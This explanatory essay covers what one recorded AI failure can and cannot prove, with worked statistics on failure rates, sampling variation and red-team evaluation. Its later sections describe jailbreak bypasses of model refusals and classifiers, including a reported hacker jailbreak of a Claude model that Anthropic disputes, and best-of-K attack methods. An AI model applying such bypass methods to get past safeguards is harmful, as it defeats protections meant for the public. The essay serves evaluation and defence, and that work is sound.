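# What a single AI failure can prove: existence claims and prevalence claims

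## What a single AI failure can be asked to prove

Public arguments about artificial intelligence often rest on one recorded failure, such as a chatbot's false reply or a safeguard that a user got around. Such a record is enough to show that the failure can happen and to refute a promise that it never happens. It provides very little evidence about how often the failure happens, whether it affects one group of people more than another, or how the system usually behaves. People cite single examples for all these claims, but the claims need different evidence because they have different logical forms.

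### Six sentences about one screenshot

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot for the highest safe daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, and it answers 8 grams. The usual ceiling is 4 grams. The user posts a screenshot, and six people each write a one-sentence comment under it. In the table, x stands for any reply the chatbot gives to a question about a medicine dose, and W(x) means that x states a wrong dose.

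| Sentence | Logical form | What one genuine failure does to it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has given a wrong dose. | There is an x with W(x). | Proves it | One genuine case |
| It never gives a wrong dose. | For every x, not W(x). | Refutes it | One case against it, or a check of every reply in its scope |
| It gives a wrong dose in 5% of dose questions. | Wrong replies ÷ all dose replies = 0.05 | Leaves it open | A count of failures and of all the replies in a fair sample |
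| It gives wrong doses more often to patients with weak kidneys. | Rate in group A > rate in group B | Leaves it open | Both rates, measured in the same way |
| It typically gives wrong doses. | x's are W, with no quantity stated | Leaves it open | A stated quantity and population, then a count |
| It cannot get doses right. | No x without W(x) is possible. | Leaves it open | One right reply against the literal reading; a weaker reading needs more |

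"It has given a wrong dose" is an existence claim, a claim that something has happened, or can happen, at least once under stated conditions. "It never gives a wrong dose" is a universal claim, a claim that something always or never happens within a stated scope. The 5% sentence is a prevalence claim, which is about how often something happens in a stated population of uses. A prevalence claim needs a denominator, the number of cases in which the failure could have occurred, and someone has to choose whether to count replies, conversations or users. It also needs a reference population, the set of prompts, users or situations the rate covers. The screenshot shows one failure but provides neither the denominator nor the reference population.

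### "Some", "all" and "how often"

The standard account of why one case can settle claims about "some" and "all" comes from the philosophy of science. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, pointed out that denying an "all" statement means asserting a "there is" statement, and vice versa. To deny that all ravens are black is to say that there is a raven that is not black. A law of nature can therefore be stated as a prohibition. For example, the conservation of energy amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine". Similarly, "it never gives a wrong dose" amounts to "there is no wrong dose among its replies", and the screenshot shows one, so the claim is false. This conclusion follows by deduction, not statistics, so a second wrong dose would add nothing to the refutation.

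In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of the same book, Popper argued that people may not conclude that all swans are white, however many white swans they have seen. Similarly, a thousand correct doses neither prove "it never gets a dose wrong" nor refute "it sometimes gets a dose wrong", because the wrong one may lie outside the thousand. Popper called both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable", meaning that observation can settle each of them in one direction only.

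Popper had in mind statements with no limit in space or time, but claims about AI products usually cover one version of a model or a period of months. If a company kept every reply its chatbot gave about doses in March, someone could read them all and establish that none was wrong. For that reason, Popper classed bounded statements with singular ones. But a failure outside a claim's scope doesn't count against it, so a screenshot of a wrong reply from April can't refute a claim about March.

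A logged failure refutes the claim that a chatbot never fails that way, even if nobody can reproduce it. A defender of the chatbot might object that nobody has managed to get the 8 grams a second time. Popper gives this objection some support, since he thought a few stray observations should not overturn a scientific theory and asked for a reproducible effect. But when the biologist J. H. Woodger asked him how often somebody must actually reproduce an effect, Popper answered that in some cases even once is more than necessary. A report of white ravens in the New York zoo remains testable through witnesses and documents after the birds have died, and a server log can keep a report of a chatbot's reply testable in the same way. A failure that will not repeat is much weaker support for a theory about its cause, such as that the model mixes up two drugs, and there Popper's demand for reproducibility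 seems right.

Claims about rates differ from claims about "some" or "all" replies. Suppose the company claims that 1% of dose replies are wrong. The screenshot is consistent with that figure, but also with 0.001% and 60%. Popper argued that no finite set of observations can strictly contradict or establish a probability statement. A fair coin could land heads on every toss for as long as anyone watched, because the chance of this shrinks but never reaches zero. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 does imply existence claims, namely that each outcome will occur somewhere in the sequence. The 1% claim therefore predicts that some dose replies will be wrong, so a critic can't refute it with a screenshot of one.

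Claims about rates can still be tested. If a claim covers a finite set of past replies, counting the failures among them settles it, and a single failure rules out a rate of exactly zero. For claims about an open-ended tendency, Popper described what physicists do in practice. They adopt a rule to disregard extreme improbabilities, and they reject an estimate when they can produce systematic departures from it at will. Both methods need many replies, and confidence intervals show how far a given number of replies narrows the range of plausible rates.

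### What the remaining sentences need

Measuring a failure rate requires choosing questions without regard to whether the AI will get them wrong, then counting every answer. *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, a comparison from May 2025, did this on a small scale with ten questions about the maximum safe dose of local anaesthetics. ChatGPT gave an unsafe dose in nine. For one patient the safe limit of lidocaine was 40 milligrams, and ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both gave 270. ChatGPT's 90% is a rate with a known denominator, which the screenshot lacks, but it covers only ten anaesthetic questions put to the chatbots of that time. It would be a mistake to apply it to questions about paracetamol, let alone to a current model.

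The sentence about weak kidneys needs more evidence because it compares two rates. Ten screenshots of wrong doses for kidney patients would not support it if wrong doses were just as common for everybody else. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) shows how much work such a comparison takes. The researchers gave four chatbots the medication lists of 100 geriatric patients, in English and in German, on two dates eight days apart, and scored all 1,600 answers for quality. Scores fell as kidney function got worse, with correlations from −0.215 for ChatGPT to −0.357 for Scite, a research tool. This is decent evidence of a modest difference in chatbots of October 2024, but only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function and only five had normal function, so there is little data at either end of the scale. The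 score also covers references and disclaimers, not just the dose, so it is not quite the failure rate that the sentence under the screenshot is about.

"It typically gives wrong doses" is a generic statement, a general claim that gives no quantity, like "chatbots make things up". One reader may take it to mean that most replies give wrong doses, and another that more replies do than a person would expect. Until the speaker names a quantity and a population, readers don't know exactly what to count, and they can agree or disagree with the statement while having different rates in mind.

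One correct dose disproves the claim that a system "cannot get doses right", just as one wrong dose disproves the claim that it "never" gets one wrong. In the anaesthetics test, ChatGPT failed nine times in ten, but it answered a question about ropivacaine with 165 milligrams, exactly the reference value, so it was literally capable of a right answer. People who write "cannot" usually mean something weaker, perhaps that the system is unreliable or that it gets right answers by luck. Such claims need evidence beyond the screenshot of a wrong dose.

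### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot can generally give many replies to the same question, although the six sentences so far refer to "the chatbot's reply" as if there were only one. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and any instructions the company has placed before them. From the prompt, the model computes a score for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling.

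Temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. A low T concentrates the probability on the leading candidates and a high T spreads it out. Say that at the point where the paracetamol reply comes to its number, only two tokens are in play, and at temperature 1 "4" has a probability of 90% and "8" has 10%. At temperature 0.5 the chance of "8" drops to about 1.2%. At temperature 2 it rises to 25%. The model and the question are the same throughout, and the wrong dose is roughly twenty times as common at one setting as at the other.

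Hosted models still vary in their answers at temperature 0, even though the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to server load. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word.

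Some models vary much more than others when asked the same question repeatedly. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked small open models each multiple-choice question ten times. The models typically answered only 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, even at low temperature. Medium-sized models did much better. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) likewise found that the wording of medical answers still varied at a temperature of 0.2, although different wording can still give the same advice. Recent large models are more consistent. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran 270 prompts ten times each, and the share of prompts with consistent answers ranged from 89.6% for Qwen 3 to 97.4% for Llama 4, with GPT 5.5 at 97.0%. The bar was fairly low, since a prompt passed if its ten answers were more likely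 than not to support one another. Two replies from Claude 4.7 contradicted each other about what a secure web connection guarantees, yet both received high marks for quality.

The kind of question matters too, and dosing questions seem to be a bad kind. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave six freely available chatbots three cases of antibiotic dosing in patients with kidney failure. Each of the six investigators also put every case to one chatbot three times, in a fresh browser session each time. The daily dose varied between repeats by anything from 0 to 1000%, where 1000% means the highest recommendation was eleven times the lowest. For ChatGPT the average variation was 469%. These figures show that one reply may be a poor guide to the next, but they should not be read as current rates for dose questions in general, because the chatbots were free versions from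 the summer of 2025 and the cases were hard ones on which experts also give ranges.

"The model says 8 grams" is therefore a claim about a distribution. It may mean that 8 grams came up once or that it is the most common answer to that prompt at those settings, and those can be very different claims. Even when an answer is the most common, many trials can produce something else. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered questions about healthcare decisions ten times under each condition, and the most common answer accounted for a median of 63% to 84% of trials, depending on the question. Somebody who asked only once would quite often have got a different answer and reported it as the model's answer.

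The overall distribution of replies can be fairly steady even when individual replies vary a lot. Barbonus and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between their two dates. When *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) repeated a clinical test three times under identical conditions, GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5 on one measure. Researchers can therefore measure an average over many replies and check it again to within a few points, but a screenshot shows only one reply.

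### When an example counts

All of this assumes that the example is genuine, which a screenshot alone does not establish. Anyone can edit a web page before taking a picture of it, so a log or a shared link is better evidence. Readers also need the settings, including the version and the date, and the full input, because a user may have told the chatbot three turns earlier to play a careless doctor. The output also has to be a failure, which readers can judge only if someone settled on the right answer beforehand. Hambrick and colleagues came close to meeting all these requirements. They printed their prompts word for word, agreed on the correct doses before entering any case, and named the software versions wherever the product disclosed them, which Copilot and OpenEvidence did not. Even so, many of Claude's replies were failures by one standard and acceptable by another. Its recommendations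 agreed with the investigators' reading of the literature 69.3% of the time and with Lexicomp, a standard hospital drug reference, 27.7% of the time. A recommendation of eight grams of paracetamol a day would be a failure by either standard.

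## How much one failure says about the failure rate

A genuine screenshot of the 8-gram reply shows that the failure rate is above zero. To estimate the rate more closely, we need to know how many other replies somebody checked and how they chose the questions.

### One failure in a known number of trials

Suppose a tester draws 20 dose questions at random from those that users ask, and the chatbot gets one wrong. The observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well, calculated by a method whose range includes the true rate in at least 95% of samples.

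For small counts, statisticians often use the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Its lower limit is the failure rate at which one or more failures in 20 would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which one failure or none in 20 would happen only 2.5% of the time.

Lower limit: 1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.13%

Upper limit: (1 − p)^20 + 20p(1 − p)^19 = 0.025, so p ≈ 24.9%

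Here (1 − p)^20 is the chance that all 20 replies are right, and 20p(1 − p)^19 is the chance that exactly one is wrong. The chatbot may therefore get one dose in four wrong, or only about one in 790. The table gives the same calculation for other results. Where there were no failures, the lower limit is zero, so the whole 5% chance of error applies to the upper limit.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% range for the true rate |
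|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 failure in 20 | 5% | 0.13% to 24.9% |
| 1 failure in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% |
| 10 failures in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 0 failures in 20 | 0% | 0 to 13.9% |
| 0 failures in 300 | 0% | 0 to 0.99% |

With one failure in 20 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 200 times the lower limit. With one failure in 1,000, it is about 220 times the lower limit. Running more trials without another failure lowers both limits, but the ratio between them shrinks only with more failures. Ten failures in 10,000 trials is the same observed rate as one in 1,000, but the upper limit is less than four times the lower limit.

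The calculation assumes that the tester fixed the number of questions beforehand. Someone who stops as soon as the chatbot fails will always have one failure to report. If the true rate is 1% and many people test this way, each estimating the rate as one divided by the number of questions they asked, their estimates will average about 4.7%. Those who happen to hit a failure in the first few questions pull the average up.

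A failure on someone's first question is stronger evidence about the failure rate than it may seem. The lower limit on the rate is 2.5%, and a failure would be quite a coincidence if the true rate were one in a million. But this holds only if the person chose the question without expecting the AI to fail and would also have counted a correct answer.

### No failures in a known number of trials

The failure rate can be above zero even if a test finds no failures, but the number of replies tested sets an approximate upper limit on it. If the rate is p, the chance of n correct replies in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model answers 300 questions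 without giving a wrong dose, its rate of wrong doses is probably below 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about three million replies without a failure.

Surgeons needed the same reminder in the 1990s, when some were reporting zero deaths or complications from keyhole operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series.

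Some AI researchers already report clean results this way. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a check for false signals in an AI evaluation method. The check found none across 20 components. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of false signals, not a rate of zero, and compares that limit with a tolerance of 20% set in advance. It limits the claim to the kinds of component tested.

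The 1% from the clean test of 300 questions is an upper limit, not a best guess. If a regulator multiplied it by a million conversations, the result of 10,000 wrong doses would be roughly the worst case that fits the data, and the real number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution may backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. It recommends using whatever else is known about the event and carrying the full range of uncertainty into those predictions or decisions.

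The main effect of a first failure is to rule out a failure rate of zero. It raises the upper limit on the rate less than people might expect. At one-sided 95% confidence, the limit is 0.30% after no failures in 1,000 replies and 0.47% after one.

### One failure in an unknown number of trials

Most screenshots come without any count of the conversations that went well. Suppose there were N conversations, each with the same independent probability p of failing. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and all N go well with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

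P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Take a failure that happens in one conversation in ten million, so p = 0.0000001.

| Conversations (N) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The row for 30 million is the rule of three in reverse. A failure that occurs at rate p has a 95% chance of turning up within 3/p trials, so 3/p trials without one are fairly good evidence that the rate is below p.

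A hundred million conversations is a small number for a popular system. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, 100 million queries take less than two and a half hours, and a failure that occurs once in ten million queries happens about 100 times a day.

In 100 million conversations, at least one failure is almost certain whether the failure rate is one in 100 or one in ten million, so knowing that one occurred hardly helps distinguish a common fault from a rare one. Seeing any failure would be surprising, with a chance below 2.5%, only if the rate were under about one in four billion.

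If most users never post the failures they see, one screenshot can sometimes be evidence of many more failures. Suppose users post one failure in 100. At the lower rate, the ten expected failures would produce an average of 0.1 screenshots, and the chance of seeing any would be about 10%. At a rate of one in 100,000, there would be about 1,000 failures and ten screenshots, so seeing at least one would be nearly certain. On these assumptions, a screenshot is evidence for the higher rate because it is about ten times as likely at that rate. But this comparison depends on the share of failures that people post, which nobody has measured and which probably varies a lot, since a funny or shocking reply spreads further than a dull one.

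Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. For an effect that appeared only after a drug went on sale, the guidance recommends applying the rule of three to the trials, where the number of patients is known. However, a small trial can make the effect look more frequent than it is.

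### Running the failing prompt again

A critic without a denominator can still run the failing prompt again. Suppose the critic asks the paracetamol question 100 more times, each in a fresh session, and 30 of the replies say 8 grams. The exact interval is 21% to 40%, which is a useful estimate of how often this wording fails on this version at these settings. The count should exclude the original reply, because the critic chose the prompt for having produced it.

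These runs do not estimate the failure rate across prompts. That rate is a weighted average,

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where p₁ is the failure rate of the first prompt and w₁ is its share of all use. If one dose question in a million has this exact wording, the prompt adds 0.3 × 0.000001 to the overall rate, or about one failure in 3.3 million questions. All the other terms are still unknown. The chatbot may get similar wordings wrong just as often, or there may be something odd about this one. A thousand further runs would narrow the 21% to 40% and reveal nothing more about the other prompts. To learn about those, the critic would do better to ask 100 different questions once each.

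Many safety tests combine the two approaches by taking several replies to each of many prompts, which makes the number of trials easy to misread. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint by Kaur of the security company APIsec, gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2. According to Kaur, Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and four of them produced a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four in 328 is 1.2%, with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful replies.

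Users receive replies, so the rate per reply matters more to them. If one bad reply out of five was enough for a prompt to count, the four prompts produced between four and 20 bad replies, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. For one of these prompts, the card mentions problems in about half the replies. The 1,640 replies are not independent trials, because a prompt that has produced one bad reply is more likely than others to produce a second.

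Statisticians call this clustering, and it also affects tests with one reply per prompt if many of the prompts are rewordings of one another. The usual correction divides the number of trials by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of trials in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, every trial counts in full. If ρ is 1, a whole cluster is worth one trial. Kaur gives the case of 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of only 0.1, where the design effect is 3.4. A clean test of 300 such prompts is then worth about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to something like 3.4%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

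### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Repeated runs are much more useful when a tester does them for a whole sample of prompts, not just one that has already failed. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea. For each query they measured its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might comply with a query only once in 1,000 replies. The elicitation probability would then be 0.1%, but the model would almost always pass a test that samples one reply per query.

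If each query has its own probability, the formula for at least one failure becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure, and a small test is unlikely to include the worst ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest failure probability rises with the number of queries, and that its negative logarithm shrinks by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. They fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to a larger number of queries.

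In an invented example, the worst query in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives 3.1 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of 4.6%, and then 2.0 for the worst in 100,000, or 13%. A test in which no query failed more than 1% of the time can therefore point to a query that fails 13% of the time.

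The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts of the highest probability were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of just the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The researchers also found that the chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

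A factor of ten is a wide margin, though, and the test was easier than real use would be. In most of the experiments, the researchers computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence, such as a statement about making chlorine gas, because sampling thousands of replies to every query would have taken too much computation. When they did sample replies, from Claude 3.5 Haiku on a smaller set of queries, they correctly predicted three times in four whether the highest probability would pass 50%. The larger sets of queries also came from the same source as the small ones, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The researchers did not test that situation or the step from thousands of queries to billions, although they expect the method to work at that scale. The forecast also depends on ten data points, so an unlucky sample can make it inaccurate.

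### Comparing two possible rates

People often disagree about which of two rates is correct. For example, a company might claim that an update has halved its model's rate of harmful replies from 0.1% to 0.05%, while a critic thinks the rate is still 0.1%. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result supports one view over the other. It is the probability of the result if the rate is 0.1%, divided by its probability if the rate is 0.05%. A ratio above 1 supports the critic, a ratio below 1 supports the company, and a ratio of exactly 1 supports neither.

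Kaur works this out for 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set of harmful requests called AdvBench.

| Result in 520 prompts | Probability at 0.1% | Probability at 0.05% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 |
| Exactly one failure | 30.9% | 20.1% | 1.54 |

Neither result is strong evidence. Someone who began with even odds that the critic was right would raise that probability to 61% after one failure and lower it to 44% after a clean test. The failure is only modestly stronger evidence here than the clean test.

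At higher rates the order changes. If p is the higher rate and the lower one is half of it, the likelihood ratio for one failure in n prompts is

2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n − 1)

The 2 comes from the failure itself, which is twice as probable at the higher rate. The rest comes from the 519 prompts that did not fail, which count in the company's favour. For rare failures the second part is close to 1, so the failure has more effect than the passes. As p grows, 519 passes become harder to reconcile with the higher rate, and the second part shrinks.

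Kaur defines the crossing rate as the failure rate at which one failure and a clean test are equally strong evidence. For a claimed halving, it equals ln 2 / n, where n is the number of prompts. With 520 prompts, the crossing rate is 0.133%. At that rate, one failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 1.41, and a clean test divides them by the same amount. With 100,000 prompts, the crossing rate drops to about 0.0007%.

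A single failure in 520 prompts doesn't help distinguish a failure rate of about 0.27% from half that rate. The expected numbers of failures are 1.4 and 0.7, and the probability of exactly one failure is about 35% in both cases. When the higher rate is above 0.27%, one failure supports the lower rate. For example, with rates of 1% and 0.5%, the expected numbers of failures are 5.2 and 2.6, so one failure is fewer than expected at either rate. Its probability is 2.8% at the higher rate and 19% at the lower one, which favours the lower rate, and therefore the company, by almost seven to one.

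The algebra is right, but Kaur's summary slightly overstates the result by saying that a clean test outweighs a single failure above the crossing rate. This is true between 0.133% and 0.27%, where the two results favour different rates. Above 0.27%, both favour the lower rate, and a clean test favours it more strongly.

The result also depends on which two rates are being compared. Suppose the company claimed a rate of one in a million and the critic said 1%. One failure in 520 tests would then favour the critic by about 54 to one, because a model as safe as the company claimed would hardly ever fail in so short a test. The same result would count against the critic's 1% if the alternative were 0.5%.

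The rarer failures are, the more prompts a tester needs to run without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate has halved. Kaur calculates that raising the odds of such a claim tenfold takes 458 prompts if the original rate was 1%, 4,602 if it was 0.1%, and 46,049 if it was 0.01%.

A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Kaur imagines a team of expert attackers who would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. The same drop would take about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list at the 0.1% rate. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.06, which is one reason to read attack success rates with care. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team sends 100 messages,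 because each message builds on earlier replies.

### Whether the model can do it at all

One failure is much stronger evidence about whether the model can produce an output at all than about how often it does. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio for a reproduced failure as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the test would report the failure even though the model cannot produce it, perhaps because the scorer misread a harmless reply. If ε is 1%, the ratio is 100, so the same failure that changed the odds between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by a factor of 1.54 can nearly settle whether the model can produce the output. Kaur warns against comparing the two ratios as if they measured the same thing.

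A clean test has a ratio close to 1 on the question of ability, since a model that produces the output very rarely would probably pass too. This is true only while the number of prompts times the failure rate is small, although Kaur says it is true for any number of prompts. If an able model would produce the output once in a million tries, 520 clean prompts provide almost no evidence about ability. Three million clean prompts would have a ratio of 0.05, which is decent evidence that the model is not able in that sense.

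Programmers know this asymmetry from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, even at some tens of microseconds each. Dijkstra concluded that nobody could show the circuit to be correct without looking at how it was built. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on the remark, points out an exception for functions with few enough inputs to test every one. Even for Dijkstra's circuit, correct answers to 300 randomly chosen multiplications would have been good evidence that it got fewer than 1% of all possible multiplications wrong.

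## Safeguards, guarantees and causes: claims one example can settle

A single failure is strongest as evidence against a claim that it cannot happen, and claims about safeguards often come close to this. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a system from producing certain outputs. A developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and replies. A bypass, usually called a jailbreak when the system is a chatbot, is an input that gets the system to produce what the safeguard is meant to prevent. One genuine bypass proves that somebody can get past the safeguard.

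### Why one bypass is enough

Ordinary users come across a failing prompt by accident, and the wording that made the chatbot answer 8 grams was so rare that it hardly affected the overall failure rate. But an adversary, someone who is trying to get the forbidden output, can type that wording on purpose and get the 8-gram answer three times in ten. The overall rate depends on what most users happen to ask, so it doesn't measure how often an adversary would succeed.

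An adversary can also try again. If each try has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 97%, and failed tries waste little except time. Whoever finds a working technique can reuse and share it. Everyone uses the same model, so a technique that took one person months to find may take the next person a minute to copy. A safeguard that holds in 99.99% of ordinary conversations could therefore be useless against the few people it is meant to stop.

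The proof covers only the version that the adversary attacked. Developers can retrain a model or adjust a classifier once they learn of a technique, and the old example then shows nothing about the new version.

### What the example must show

An example of a bypass must be genuine, and the reply must contain content that is actually harmful. In 2023 Yong and colleagues claimed that one technique succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed part of a reply that looked like instructions for a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this, read the replies in full, and found them generally empty or incoherent, with nothing anyone could act on. Several earlier evaluations had counted any reply that did not refuse as a success.

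Souly and colleagues proposed a score that also takes the content into account:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, and the researchers convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that complies but has no useful content.

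Souly and colleagues compared this score and several older methods with human judgements of 1,361 replies. A simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank techniques in the opposite order to the human judgements, with a correlation of −0.39. The new score overstated success by only 0.01, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The researchers were testing their own method, but HarmBench, a classifier another group released at about the same time, did nearly as well, which makes the result easier to believe.

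One reason for the empty replies is that techniques that get past a model's refusals tend to make its answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 techniques on forbidden requests to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and on harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both tests, the techniques that reduced refusals most tended to lower the quality of the answers. Most of the 37 scored poorly against models with safety training, but an adversary who picked the best technique for each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three models tested. It was therefore true that someone could bypass these models, even though published success rates were exaggerated.

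Those models are old, but the scoring method is still in use, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints its instructions. Neither rating directly measures whether an answer is correct, and the instructions are to choose the higher score when in doubt. A confident but false recipe could score well. Such errors may be tolerable in an average over hundreds of replies, but when a claim rests on one reply, somebody who knows the subject should read that reply.

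The content must also be something the safeguard is supposed to stop. For example, in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have got useful information from it on explosives, cybersecurity and other sensitive topics. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs. This could be true because the product switches to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for requests in the most sensitive areas. Anthropic also said that the remaining outputs contained only general information from public sources, and that talking the model out of its refusals does not disable the separate classifiers, which enforce the strongest protections.

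If Anthropic's account is right, the outputs that did come from Fable 5 refute the claim that its refusals always hold, but not the claim about the classifiers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders can't tell from a screenshot which model wrote a reply. Pliny also published what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Anthropic says it doesn't try to keep these secret and publishes them itself, so revealing them doesn't bypass any safeguard.

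Anthropic gave that explanation in a detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. For example, they should block writing malware, but not debugging or questions about historical vulnerabilities. The list is useful for judging later examples, but Anthropic published it only after the disputes of June. A developer who defines a safeguard's scope after seeing an example can always exclude that example, so a scope published beforehand is much better evidence of what the safeguard was for.

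Finally, the adversary must be able to do what the tester did. A tester inside a company may change the system prompt or switch off the classifiers, which a customer using the ordinary app can't do. If the model then produces harmful output, the test shows that the model is capable of it but doesn't show that a customer could get it. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the adversary can change nearly everything, so the same test would show that an adversary could get the harmful output.

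### What one bypass leaves open

Developers look for bypasses through red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that red teaming often serves as a type of "existence proof", without trying to measure anything. They don't object to this use, but they criticize researchers who turn the results into attack success rates and then conclude that one system is safer than another, or that one technique works better. An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that the attacker is judged to have achieved, given a stated number of tries per goal.

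The number of tries can greatly change the success rate. Huang and colleagues reported success on 89% of goals for their own technique and 31% for a rival, both against the model Llama 2. But they collected 392 replies per goal for theirs and only one for the rival. From the 392, they picked the most promising reply and counted the goal as achieved if that reply passed. A goal with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so the comparison cannot show which technique is better.

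If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of success per try for each goal, the two kinds of rate are

one try per goal: average of p₁, p₂, p₃ …

best of K tries: average of 1 − (1 − p₁)^K, 1 − (1 − p₂)^K, 1 − (1 − p₃)^K …

An attack's success rate estimates how often the attack works when each goal gets one try, but when the best of K tries counts, it estimates the share of goals for which the attack works at least once. "The attacker achieved this goal" is then an existence claim, because one successful try makes it true. The best-of-K rate is a sensible measure for an adversary who has K tries, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of replies that are harmful.

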